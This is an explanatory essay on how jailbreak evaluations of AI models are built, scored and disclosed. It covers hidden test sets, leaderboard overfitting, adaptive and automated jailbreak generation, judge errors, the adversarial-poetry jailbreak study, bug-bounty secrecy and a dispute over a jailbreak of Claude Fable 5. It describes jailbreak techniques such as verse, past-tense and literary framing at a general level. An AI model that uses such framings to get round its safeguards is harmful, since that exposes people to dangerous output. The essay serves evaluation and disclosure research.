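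Comparing results on the two sets cannot reveal that a developer has tuned a system to both, perhaps after logging the official prompts. To detect such tuning, MLCommons generated a reserve set of prompts. It can move some of these into the official test and check whether systems do worse on them than on the older prompts. The reserve set also supplied prompts for a later test in a secure enclave.

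This check needs many new prompts because modern systems rarely fail. Suppose a system gives unsafe answers to 2% of the old prompts and 4% of 1,000 new ones. The margin of error on the new figure is about 1.2 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 50 new prompts, 4% would be two failures, which could easily be due to chance. Testers also need to add new prompts regularly, because a prompt is no longer in reserve once someone has run it.

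The MLCommons jailbreak test does not get the full benefit of this design. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes a draft version that took its plain requests from the practice set, and version 1.0 also chose its requests from a public pool. MLCommons kept the adversarial versions secret, but developers could already have trained on the plain requests.

Training on a test's plain requests could widen the Resilience Gap even if the system became no easier to jailbreak. For example, a system might fail on 10% of plain requests and 18% of adversarial ones, a gap of 8 points. If its developer trained on the plain requests, the first figure might fall to 2% while the second stayed the same. The gap would double to 16 points, and the system would look less resilient. Readers therefore need both failure rates as well as the gap.

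### Why a hidden set wears out

A developer who never sees a prompt can still learn about the test from its scores. If the developer repeatedly changes a system and keeps only the changes that improve its score, some of those changes will have helped only by chance on those particular prompts. Over many rounds, the system comes to fit the hidden set better than it fits new cases.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, worked out how bad this can get in machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit answers to test questions and a public leaderboard shows their scores. Their worst case requires no skill:

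1. An entrant submits k sets of random yes-or-no answers to n questions.
2. The entrant discards every set that got less than half of them right.
3. For each question, the entrant submits the majority answer among the remaining sets.

The surviving sets agree with the correct answers slightly more often than chance, by on the order of 1/√n. When the sets are combined, these small advantages grow in proportion to k, while the random errors partly cancel and grow only in proportion to √k. The final answers therefore beat chance by on the order of √(k/n) on the scored questions, but they are still right only half the time on other questions.

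With k = 100 submissions and n = 12,000 questions, Blum and Hardt's formula, √(k/n), gives an error of about 0.09, or nine percentage points. For the 1,000 questions in one AILuminate category, it gives about 32 points. The formula leaves out a constant multiplier, so the true errors could be several times larger or smaller. Most of the error comes from using each score to choose the next submission. If the entrant had fixed all 100 submissions before seeing any scores, the error would grow only like √((log k)/n), which is about two points for 12,000 questions.

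Real competitions can be much less affected. Blum and Hardt also studied a photo-rating contest with 200 teams, 1,785 usable submissions and a leaderboard based on 3,600 photos. They found little overfitting, and the public scores differed from scores on a separate hidden set by about as much as chance would produce. The teams were presumably trying to rate photos well, and they averaged only nine submissions each.

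The worst case also applies only partly to safety tests. A competitor can choose each answer separately, but a developer submits a whole chatbot and cannot easily set its response to each prompt without seeing the prompts. A developer who wants a perfect score could more easily make the chatbot refuse everything, which AILuminate would not catch because it doesn't measure whether answers are useful. The more realistic danger is that honest developers will repeatedly adjust filters and instructions until the score improves. This would lower the ASR for the same reason, but probably by much less than nine points.

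Testers can keep a test reliable for longer by revealing less. Blum and Hardt's Ladder method releases a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 makes the worst-case error of an ordinary leaderboard ten times larger, but raises the Ladder's guaranteed limit on error by only about a quarter. An entrant with several accounts can weaken this protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test questions must grow in proportion to the number of accounts to keep the error down. A company that submits 27 private versions under different names may cause much the same problem.

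AILuminate limits feedback more simply, by returning grades without showing developers which official prompts their systems failed. Each grade covers a range of results. If the reference system gives unsafe answers to 4% of prompts, "Good" covers everything between 2% and 6%, so most small adjustments to a system don't change its grade. MLCommons also does not let developers run the official test on demand. However, Ghosh and colleagues did not adopt a strict limit on the number of evaluations, which is k in Blum and Hardt's formula.

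### Attackers who adapt

Some critics would say that withholding a fixed test set protects the wrong kind of test. A fixed set contains attacks that somebody wrote before encountering the system, whereas a real attacker reads each refusal and tries again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against jailbreaks. Ghosh and colleagues concede this about their own benchmark, writing that an expert who adapted to a specific model would get a "substantially higher unsafe rate". In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of automated improvement.

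This is a decisive objection to treating a low ASR on a fixed set as proof that a system can resist a determined attacker, but a much weaker objection to having a fixed set. Adaptive tests are hard to compare because each system faces different prompts, and the result depends on the attacker's skill and budget. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) notes that even small changes in the setup can greatly alter the success rate. With a fixed set, every system faces the same prompts, so a tester can rank the systems or see whether an update made one worse. A high ASR on a fixed set is also a bad sign whatever an adaptive test would show, since a system that fails against old attacks is unlikely to do better against new ones.

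Adaptive tests may be more informative if testers report how much effort a jailbreak took instead of a success rate. The UK AI Security Institute jailbroke every system it tested, but some took longer than others. Adaptive tests are also less prone to contamination because testers can write new prompts for each system, although a developer who logs one session can still prepare for the same methods next time.

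### Replacing prompts instead of hiding them

Testers could also let the prompts leak and make new ones. Zhang and colleagues built a system that automates this. It takes 200 harmful goals from a public benchmark, uses existing jailbreak methods to produce many candidate prompts, and keeps those that work best on four small open models. Testers can renew the test by running the process again, perhaps with newer models or methods.

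The team then tried the resulting prompts on ten other models. The most effective selection had an average ASR of 81.8%, compared with 53.1% for a random selection from the same candidates and 18.4% for HarmBench, the public benchmark that supplied the goals. But the most effective selection covered only 77.5% of the 200 goals. Another, which took prompts for every goal in turn, had an ASR of 73.3% and distinguished better between the models. The prompts also worked on newer and larger systems in a wider check on 13 models.

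Renewing the test set works well against memorised wording. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their maths problems, the contaminated models lost their entire advantage, and new jailbreak prompts should expose a chatbot that has learned only the old ones. Renewal works less well against a developer who tunes a system to the test's method. Zhang and colleagues' goals and jailbreak methods are all public, so a developer could run the same process and train on thousands of similar prompts. The next official set would then differ from those prompts only in its wording. Testers would need to add goals and methods that the developer could not have predicted, and keep them secret until the test.

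Replacing prompts frequently also makes scores harder to compare over time, as with the versions of the MLCommons jailbreak test. If the attack success rate (ASR) falls from 9% to 6% after the prompts change, a tester can look for the reason by running the old and new sets on the same unchanged model, provided it is still available. If that model's ASR also drops from 9% to 6%, the new prompts are easier to resist and the system under test has probably not improved.

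Renewing a test set does not remove the risk of misuse either. A set that works on four-fifths of attempts against models it was not built for is close to the most dangerous thing a tester could publish, and attackers could use the program that produces it to generate new prompts indefinitely. Renewal is more useful for limiting how long prompts must stay secret, because a tester who has replaced a set can release any of its prompts that no longer work on systems in use. MLCommons expects to replace AILuminate's prompts from time to time and has reserved the right to release them under a public licence.

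## What outsiders can check when the prompts are secret

Until a tester retires and releases a test set, outsiders have to judge the result from whatever else the tester publishes, which may be a single percentage or everything except the wording of the attacks. The percentage depends on at least five choices: which prompts the tester used, how many attempts it allowed, which version of the model it tested, who judged the responses, and how it averaged the results. Readers can examine some of these choices without seeing the prompts.

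### What an attack success rate depends on

Poorly chosen prompts can undermine a result regardless of the attack used. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) read the 160 "harmful" requests used in an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of a company's policy would forbid. Ten concerned political activities, and the earlier comparison had reported success rates above 80% for them on two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues could check the requests against OpenAI's policy only because the prompts were public. They found that answering would clearly break the policy in only one of the ten political cases, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

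The number of attempts can matter even more. Counting a success in any of four attempts turned the bookshop's 9% into 36%. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same problem in a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The paper had taken the best of 392 responses to each request for its own method and a single response for the rival. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

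1 − (1 − p)^K

With p at 1%, this comes to 98% over 392 attempts. An attack that almost never works can therefore look almost perfect.

The team also gave the 160 plain requests to an older Llama model 50 times each, without a jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The earlier comparison had reported 31% for the same model with one attempt per request, and 88% for its best jailbreak. These figures aren't strictly comparable because the settings and judges differed, but repeated attempts may account for some of the apparent power of sophisticated attacks.

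A model's settings matter because chatbots normally choose their words partly at random. A tester can switch off this randomness so that the model always gives its most likely answer. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) did this with four small open-weight models and 100 harmful requests, and all four scored 0%. The team then traced other likely answers up to a fixed length and added up the probabilities of those that a judge considered harmful. The total was 0.4% for two of the models and 21% for a third. Outsiders usually can't repeat this analysis on a company's chatbot because it requires the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word.

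Nguyen, Menon and colleagues got a success rate of 96.0% or 2.7% for the same type of attack, depending on the judge. The rates differed partly because their simplest judge counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success. For one model, 31 of the 50 final responses just translated the request back into English, and nobody could have told from the percentages that these harmless translations were counted as successes.

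The average success rate also depends on whether it includes the unmodified requests. With that simplest judge, the mean over eight attacks was 68.3%, and adding the unmodified requests as a ninth row reduces it to 62.1%. Both averages are correct, but a reader who doesn't know which one a report uses could mistake the difference for an improvement in safety.

### What each level of release lets a reader test

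The table shows what a reader can learn about each choice as a tester releases more. Each column includes everything in the columns to its left.

| Choice | Totals only | Method | Item-level results | Random sample of prompts | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Nothing | Number, source and categories | Whether a few prompts cause most failures | Whether typical prompts ask for something harmful | Quality of every prompt |
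| Attempts | Nothing | Whether a comparison is fair | Effect of a different counting rule, if the list covers every attempt | No more than before | Result of a rerun |
| Model version | Nothing | Which version and settings | No more than before | Results on the sample, if the version still exists | Result of a rerun, if the version still exists |
| Judge | Nothing | Rubric and reported error rates | How often judges disagreed, if the list separates them | No more than before, unless responses come with the prompts | Accuracy of every verdict |
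| Averaging | Nothing | Which average the tester used | Whether the average is right | No more than before | Whether the average is right |

Testers lose little by describing their method, and the description helps readers a great deal. In one comparison, a description was enough to show that one side had 392 tries and the other had one. Yet Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and omit the calculation from their published code.

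A sample of prompts is harder to interpret. If the tester chooses it, readers may see only the best prompts, or only the mildest. A random sample avoids this but may contain prompts too dangerous to print. If the tester replaces those with safer ones, the sample no longer represents the full set, and readers should know how many prompts the tester replaced.

Others may be unable to reproduce a score even when every prompt is released. Nguyen and colleagues print all 50 of their requests and the instructions for one of their judges, but they acknowledge that they don't specify some details of how they selected responses for grading. A tester has to record such details during the test. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the logs from earlier work were not detailed enough for their purposes, so they ran new experiments.

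### The adversarial poetry study

A widely reported Italian study shows how much readers can check when the most important prompts are secret. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models are more likely to answer harmful requests when they are written as verse. They wrote 20 such poems, sent each one once to 25 models from nine companies, and reported an average attack success rate (ASR) of 62%. Instead of the poems, they published a harmless imitation about baking a cake.

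To test whether the effect depended on their own writing, the researchers also had an AI model turn 1,200 prompts from the AILuminate benchmark into verse. The attack success rate was 8.08% for the plain prompts and 43.07% for the verse.

The paper gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each model and each poem, but not the verdict for each model-poem pair. Readers can still recount the unsafe responses in two ways. Multiplying each model's rate by the 20 poems and adding the results gives 310, as does multiplying each poem's rate by the 25 models and adding those results. This is 62% of the 500 responses, which matches the headline figure. A miscount would probably have made the two totals disagree, but the recount can't show that the published results are right.

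Readers can also use the reported results to settle a contradiction in the text. According to the abstract, verse raised success rates to "up to 18 times" those of the plain prompts, while the introduction gives a maximum of three times. Both figures remain after revision. Three times can't be the maximum, since the rate more than tripled for seven of the nine companies. The larger figure comes from one model, Qwen3-Max, whose rate rose from 2.93% to 55.44%, or about 19 times the original. It is roughly right for that model, the most extreme case, but a poor summary of the study, because the rate across all the models rose about fivefold.

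Other statements in the paper also disagree with its results:

- The text puts Anthropic's models at 45–55% on the 20 poems, but the listed rates are 10%, 35% and 45%.
- It describes eight of the poems as being about weapons and three about loss of control over AI, whereas the list of results has seven and four.
- It claims that verse weakened the safeguards of every model tested, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe answers to the converted prompts (0.60%) than to the plain ones (2.27%).
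- The introduction describes human checks on 5% of all outputs. The methods section reports checks on 600 outputs out of about 60,000, which is 1%.

None of these slips changes the main result, and readers can find them only because the team published far more than a total.

The averages also depend on how one weights the models. The 62% is the average with each model weighted equally, so OpenAI, with five models in the test, counts for more than Meta, with two. Weighting each company equally raises the average to 65%, and the average for the converted prompts from 43% to about 46%.

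Readers can't answer several important questions without the poems, including how the team chose them. Bisconti and colleagues refer to the "Top 20" curated prompts in one place but don't say how many they wrote. The 62% figure describes their typical poem if they wrote 20 and used them all, but only their best work if they wrote 100 and kept the most successful. Readers also can't tell whether the request in each poem matches the plain request behind it. The team doesn't report a rate for the 20 poems' requests in plain language, so it measured the effect of verse only with the converted prompts.

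Outsiders can reproduce part of the study directly. They can probably get the plain prompts, because AILuminate's public demo set has the same number, 1,200. The judges were three open-weight models, and the paper includes their grading criteria. Anyone with access to the same model versions could therefore rerun the plain half of the test and check whether the result is again 8.08%. They could not rerun the verse half exactly, because the model that converted the prompts used five of the secret poems as style examples, and different examples would produce different verse.

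### How much 20 prompts can show

One of the 25 models, GPT-5 Nano, gave no unsafe answers to the 20 poems. Its true failure rate on poems of this kind could still be well above zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in 20 independent attempts is (1 − r)^20. The upper end of an exact 95% interval is the value of r at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

(1 − r)^20 = 0.025, so r = 1 − 0.025^(1/20) ≈ 0.17

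A score of 0% on 20 prompts is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 17%. A model would need to complete 72 prompts without a failure to bring that limit below 5%, and 368 to bring it below 1%. The same calculation applies when readers inspect a random sample of prompts from a large set. If they find nothing wrong with 20 prompts, up to about 17% of the set could still be faulty.

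Small samples also make rankings unreliable. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models resist verse better, citing failure rates of 0%, 5% and 10% for GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5. Those are zero, one and two failures, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The 1,200 converted prompts are better evidence, because the three models' failure rates on them were 1.47%, 3.73% and 6.14%, in the same order and with gaps too large to be due to chance.

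Some of the 20 poems were more effective than others, with the best working on 84% of the 25 models and the worst on 24%. The 500 responses therefore can't be treated as 500 separate tests, which is the assumption needed to get a margin of error of about four points either way on the 62%. Adding a twenty-sixth model would provide another 20 responses but no information about how a twenty-first poem would perform.

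The spread between the poems gives a more realistic margin of about eight points, for a 95% interval of 54% to 70%. The 500 responses give only about as much information as 170 independent ones would about how well such poems work on these 25 models. Even this estimate is generous, because it treats the 20 poems as a random sample of those the team might have written. It also ignores how much the results might differ on other models, although the individual rates for these 25 range from 0% to 100%.

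The subjects of the poems also affected the average. The six about cyberattacks succeeded 78% of the time on average, and the three about manipulating people 44%. A set with more poems about manipulation would probably have produced a lower overall average from the same models. Readers can work this out from the published rates, but they can't tell whether manipulation is harder to elicit or whether those three poems were weaker.

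### How judge errors distort a low score

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss a real failure, or it can count a harmless response as one. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it catches, and its specificity is the share of harmless responses that it correctly passes. Chouldechova and colleagues use these to calculate the rate that a tester should expect to report:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

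Suppose a system's true failure rate is 2%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The reported rate will be 0.90 × 2% + 0.05 × 98%, or 6.7%. That is more than triple the true rate, and nearly three-quarters of the responses counted as failures are harmless. If the true rate were 50%, the same judge would report 47.5%. Judge errors therefore distort the results most for the systems that seem safest, because nearly all their responses are harmless and wrongly flagging even a small share of them can produce more false failures than real ones.

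A reader who knows the judge's error rates can recover the true 2% by subtracting the 5% false alarm rate from 6.7% and dividing by 85% (the sensitivity minus the false alarm rate). In practice, testers only estimate these error rates. If people had checked the judge on 600 harmless responses, its false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.3% to 6.7%, and the corrected failure rate anywhere from zero to about 4%. To report a very low rate, a tester therefore needs either a large human check of the judge or people to review every response it marks as a failure.

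Repeated attempts compound a judge's errors. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses would, given 50 responses per request, record a failure on about 39.5% of requests even if the system never failed. In one experiment, they asked an older Llama model 50 plain requests 100 times each. The measured failure rate was 100%, 80% or 50% of requests, depending on the judge, while one researcher's informal reading of the responses suggested about 42%. Some responses counted as failures were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

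A judge's errors can also differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two imaginary systems that each fail half the time, and a judge that classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. The judge misses more real failures from one system and raises more false alarms about the other, so the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%, a 14-point difference that doesn't exist. Researchers testing a real system, Claude 2.1, found that their judges often mistook one of its safe ways of responding for a failure, which rarely happened with other models. Ranking systems therefore requires the judge's error rates for each one, not just a single accuracy figure.

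For the poetry study, five people checked 600 outputs. Bisconti and colleagues report "strong agreement" between these people and the AI judges, but their account of the check doesn't include sensitivity or specificity. They argue that their figures are probably too low because they graded cautiously, but acknowledge that AI judges tend to count too many responses as unsafe. Without the responses, outsiders can't determine whether the figures are too low or too high.

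The published rates limit how wrong the judges can have been. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.60% on the converted prompts, so the judges can't have raised false alarms on more than about 0.6% of its responses. They may have made more mistakes with models that replied at length, because a long, vague poem is harder to grade than a flat refusal. But mistakes could explain the whole rise from 8% to 43% only if the judges had flagged more than a third of the harmless replies to verse, and the human check would almost certainly have revealed that. The effect is probably real, although its exact size is less certain.

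Readers can also find a possible bias in the description of the method. All three judges were among the 25 models under test, and one had also converted the 1,200 prompts into verse. AI judges may treat their own responses more leniently than those of other models. Nguyen and colleagues, who had overlap in their own experiments, recommend using a separate judge for the final score where possible and disclosing any overlap.

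### Whether writing new prompts is enough

Defenders of secrecy can reply that anyone who doubts a result can write new prompts and test the claim again. This is a good answer when the claim is that a weakness exists. Another team could confirm that verse can weaken safeguards without seeing the original 20 poems, if it wrote its own and got clearly more unsafe answers than with plain requests.

Outsiders cannot verify a particular score by writing their own prompts. Hand-written poems gave 62% and converted prompts gave 43% on the same 25 models, in tests supervised by the same laboratory. An outside team that got 43% with its own poems could not tell whether the 62% was wrong or its own poems were weaker. A result of 10% could also mean that the companies had improved their models since the study came out.

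Low scores are even harder to confirm with new prompts. If outsiders get a higher rate than the company did, their prompts may only be harder. If the company claims a rate of 1% and outsiders also get 1%, the result is reassuring about the chatbot, but it doesn't show that the company counted correctly or included all its attempts.

A shared baseline can make such comparisons more informative. A team checking the poetry study could first run the plain AILuminate prompts on the same model versions with the same judges. If it got about 8%, its setup would probably match the original, and any large difference on verse would more likely come from the verse itself. If it got 20%, it would know to look for differences in the models or judges before attributing the difference to the poems. This works only because the study used some public prompts, so testers with a secret set have good reason to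 report results on a public one as well.

There doesn't seem to be an independent replication of the poetry study yet. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), which shares its lead author, reports an ASR of 71.3% for a different literary technique on 26 models. The new technique succeeded 35–57% of the time on OpenAI's models, including the smaller ones, on which the poems had succeeded only 0–10% of the time. This supports the broader claim that unusual literary forms can weaken safeguards, and suggests that a low ASR for one technique should not be read as general resistance. The paper does not check the poetry study's 62% figure, because the prompts are different and the research teams overlap.

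*Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) repeats the "18 times" figure in its summary of the poetry study. A reader who found both papers might mistake the repeated figure for a second team's measurement. The 2025 paper also says that the models readily refused the 20 requests in ordinary prose, though the original results give no rate for these.

### What conferences and journals ask for

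In 2024, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues created JailbreakBench, a public benchmark and collection of jailbreak prompts. One of their reasons was that many papers were impossible to reproduce because researchers had withheld their prompts, kept their code private or tested commercial models that later changed.

Conferences have since tried to encourage openness without forcing researchers to publish dangerous material. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, requires authors to state in a checklist whether they have described safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. They must also state whether they provide access to their data and code, but they may answer no and give a reason. Since 2025, USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, has expected authors to share their research materials by default and to justify anything they hold back. Requiring authors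 to explain their secrecy is useful, but it doesn't help anyone check a score.

Disclosure still varies widely in 2026. MLCommons withheld its adversarial prompts. Nguyen and colleagues published their plain requests but no harmful responses. For *A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal*, Mukhopadhyay (2026) released the code, the harmful requests, the rewritten versions and the images the models produced.

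Full release can resolve questions that a paper leaves open. Mukhopadhyay's abstract reports a 100% success rate for one image generator, but a later table reports 65.9%. The two figures may be based on different numbers of attempts, and a reader with the code and data can check. But that reader also has a set of prompts that, according to the paper, work more than half the time on models they were not written for. A clear counting rule and a list of results by request would provide most of what a reader needs to explain the discrepancy, and neither requires publishing a working attack.

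### What to report when the prompts stay secret

A tester who withholds prompts can still publish enough to rule out many errors. Nguyen and colleagues list the records that another researcher would need to check and repeat an evaluation, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining exactly what a rate measures before comparing it with another. STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, has a similar aim of helping outsiders judge how rigorous a test was. Applied to secret jailbreak prompts, this advice suggests that a report should include:

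- **The claim.** What counts as a failure, with the full rubric, and whether the percentage refers to attempts or to requests with at least one successful attempt.
- **The prompts.** How many the tester wrote, how many it discarded and why, where they came from, and how many cover each kind of harm.
- **The system.** The exact model version, its settings, any additional filters and the dates of the test.
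- **The attempts.** How many the tester allowed for each request, when it stopped, and how often the same system failed on plain requests with the same number of attempts.
- **The judge.** Which person or model graded the responses, whether it had any other role in the test, and its sensitivity and specificity for each system.
- **The results.** A verdict for every numbered prompt on every system, the averaging method, and a margin of error that allows for the same prompts appearing many times.
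- **A public comparison.** The result of the same procedure on a public set of prompts.
- **The withholding.** What the tester is keeping back, for which reason, who can see it and when it will become public.

The tester should replace the names of attack techniques with neutral codes if the list would otherwise show attackers which technique works on which system. It may also have to delay publishing the verdicts for a system until the developer has fixed the weakness. The remaining items would give an attacker almost no help, so a company can't use the danger of its prompts to justify withholding the number of attempts or the judge's error rates.

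The tester could further increase trust in the report by publishing a hash commitment, a short code computed from the prompt file that doesn't reveal its contents. If anyone later changed the file, it would no longer match the code. The tester could also ask an outside reviewer to confirm that it had removed details only because they were hazardous, not because they were embarrassing.

The bookshop's report could fit all this on a page. Besides the counts behind the 9%, it would give the chatbot's version, the test date, the number of rewrites the tester discarded, and a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 14%. A list of 200 numbered verdicts would let customers confirm the count, and a human check would show how often the judge was wrong. Customers would still not know how strong the four rewrites were unless someone other than the tester read them.

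## Confidentiality agreements and delayed publication of jailbreaks

AI companies recruit outsiders to look for jailbreaks through bug bounties, programmes that pay for reports of flaws. Outsiders who find a jailbreak know how strong it is, but they may have signed an agreement to tell only the developer. Secrecy gives the company time to fix the weakness before criminals can use it. But the agreement may still apply after the fix, when there is much less reason for secrecy.

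### From application to silence

OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for universal jailbreaks that get their models to help with biological weapons. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes the usual process. A researcher applies and, if accepted, signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep information secret. Anthropic then provides a set of harmful biological questions and free access to its latest model with its filters on. The researcher looks for one technique that gets the model to answer the questions in detail, and reports it. Anthropic grades the answers against an internal rubric and pays up to $35,000, at its sole discretion.

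OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that would get answers to five questions without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward.

Participants in Anthropic's programme may say that it exists and that they belong to it, but they may not disclose "Any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" to anyone outside without consent. Anthropic may use and publish their submissions indefinitely. These terms date from March 2026, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave quoted the same clause in August.

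OpenAI's April terms were just as broad: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." The July announcement says only that accepted applicants "will sign a NDA". The shorter wording doesn't show that OpenAI has relaxed its rules, because participants are bound by the agreement itself, which the announcement does not reproduce.

Researchers outside these programmes have fewer options. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty. Anthropic excludes them from its ordinary security bounty but gives an email address for reporting them, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave slightly overstate the problem when they say that there is no safe way to report a weapons jailbreak outside the bounties. But Anthropic's promises of a reply within three business days and protection from legal action are written for security flaws, and the policy doesn't specify whether they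 cover an emailed jailbreak. Legal protection matters because testers usually have to break a company's usage rules to find a jailbreak.

Being well known helps testers only a little. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests unreleased models for many developers. He and Barton-Cooper report that companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act.

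### How an embargo ends in software

Software researchers have a long-established alternative called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the affected company first and agrees to an embargo, traditionally a few months, while the company prepares a fix. The finder can still warn other affected parties privately and can publish when the embargo ends.

CERT/CC, a coordination centre, has passed reports of security flaws to software companies since 1988. It helps the affected companies agree on fixes and publishes an advisory once the fixes are in place. Because the centre also holds the report, no single company can suppress it indefinitely.

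Suppose a customer finds a prompt that makes the bookshop's chatbot reveal the ending of any novel, and the same prompt works on a rival shop's chatbot. Under coordinated disclosure, both shops would be told, and the customer could eventually publish. Terms like those of Anthropic's biological bounty would require the customer to get the bookshop's consent before warning the rival, even after the bookshop had fixed its own chatbot.

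Anthropic treats ordinary security flaws in its own products differently from jailbreaks. It supports researchers' right to publish them, asks to coordinate the timing, and promises never to stop anyone from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. Researchers must still wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before they publish, and the policy sets no deadline for giving it. When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it aims to share the details after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or once a patch is out.

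Software practice has also become more secretive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who found that NDAs in bug bounties are eroding the older norms. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

### The developers' case for secrecy

There is a strong case for keeping a working jailbreak secret until it is fixed, because anyone who reads it can use it. Some danger remains after the fix, since an old jailbreak may help an attacker write a new one. Publishing the bounty's biological questions would also let a developer tune a model to them. These are good reasons to withhold prompts, test questions and details of the filters, but not to stop a researcher from saying, for example, that they found a universal jailbreak in March and the company fixed it in May.

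Google, by contrast, argues that disclosure programmes don't suit jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work, so it relies on reporting tools inside its products instead. This argument has some merit, since an embargo works best when a flaw has a definite fix, after which everyone can agree that the problem is over. OpenAI seems to make a similar distinction, as its public bounty may accept other flaws if they have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

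Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who think fixes can be much quicker, tried Google's reporting tools. One is a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", and the other is a form for reporting unlawful content, which warns that Google may take no action. Neither let them describe how a jailbreak worked. Even if Google is right that fixes take years, its engineers still need to know which methods work, and they can't learn that from a button that flags a single response.

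Strict secrecy can also expose jailbreaks to attackers. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, many people who find jailbreaks refuse to sign an NDA and instead post their findings on X, where attackers can read them before the developer has a fix. Users of the forum Hacker News objected that OpenAI's agreement silences participants and gives them no recourse if the company rejects their report. Anthropic has warned that finders might sell jailbreaks on the black market if they have no legitimate, well-paid channels for reporting them.

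Companies may also have a legal motive for silence. In 2024, legal scholars warned that a developer might avoid recording its models' risks because the record could later help someone sue it for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this may be why some reports go unanswered, but they have no direct evidence. Reports could also go unanswered because a safety team is overworked.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

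In June 2026, a dispute about one unpublished jailbreak took a widely used model offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners for defensive work.

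On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, says that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Anthropic said it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, although it had also reviewed a report it believed was behind the order. In its view, the technique exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find.

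The other side of the dispute comes mainly from *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The administration described the source of the report as a "highly credible trusted partner". According to CNAS, officials had heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5, and they issued the order when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Anthropic's statement mentions no request to do so.

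The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the report came from Amazon. Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models, including some much weaker ones, and found that all of them could write the same demonstration. It had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but led to more refusals of harmless requests.

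Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed the safeguards before the US lifted the export controls. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers considered the safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

Other experts disputed that there had been a jailbreak. Moussouris argued that defenders should be able to ask an AI system to find flaws, fix them and write tests for the repair, according to *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt*, a news report. She and more than 100 other security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to restore access.

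Anthropic's 30 June post gives more detail than its 12 June statement, which did not mention the exploit code, but readers must still rely on the company's judgement. Anthropic called the behaviour "routine defensive cybersecurity work" in the post, yet in July it listed exploit development among the high-risk activities it tries to block. The description "code demonstrating how the flaw could be exploited" could fit either a harmless demonstration or code usable in a real attack. To tell which this was, an outsider would need to read the code, or at least know which flaw it exploited and repeat the test on the other models.

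Anthropic's post describes Amazon's report but doesn't reproduce it. If Anthropic is right that the flaws were minor and known, and that weaker models could do the same work, publishing most of the report would give attackers little. There was more reason to keep it secret if the government was right to worry. The public therefore had the least access to evidence on the point in dispute. Amazon and the government also had a say in publication, so it is unclear who would have objected.

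### Measuring how serious a jailbreak is

The dispute was hard to settle partly because the industry had no agreed scale of severity. Companies usually grade reports themselves, often with unpublished rubrics, and a finding that one company considers critical may seem minor to another. Developers also have a reason to assign low severity grades, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing.

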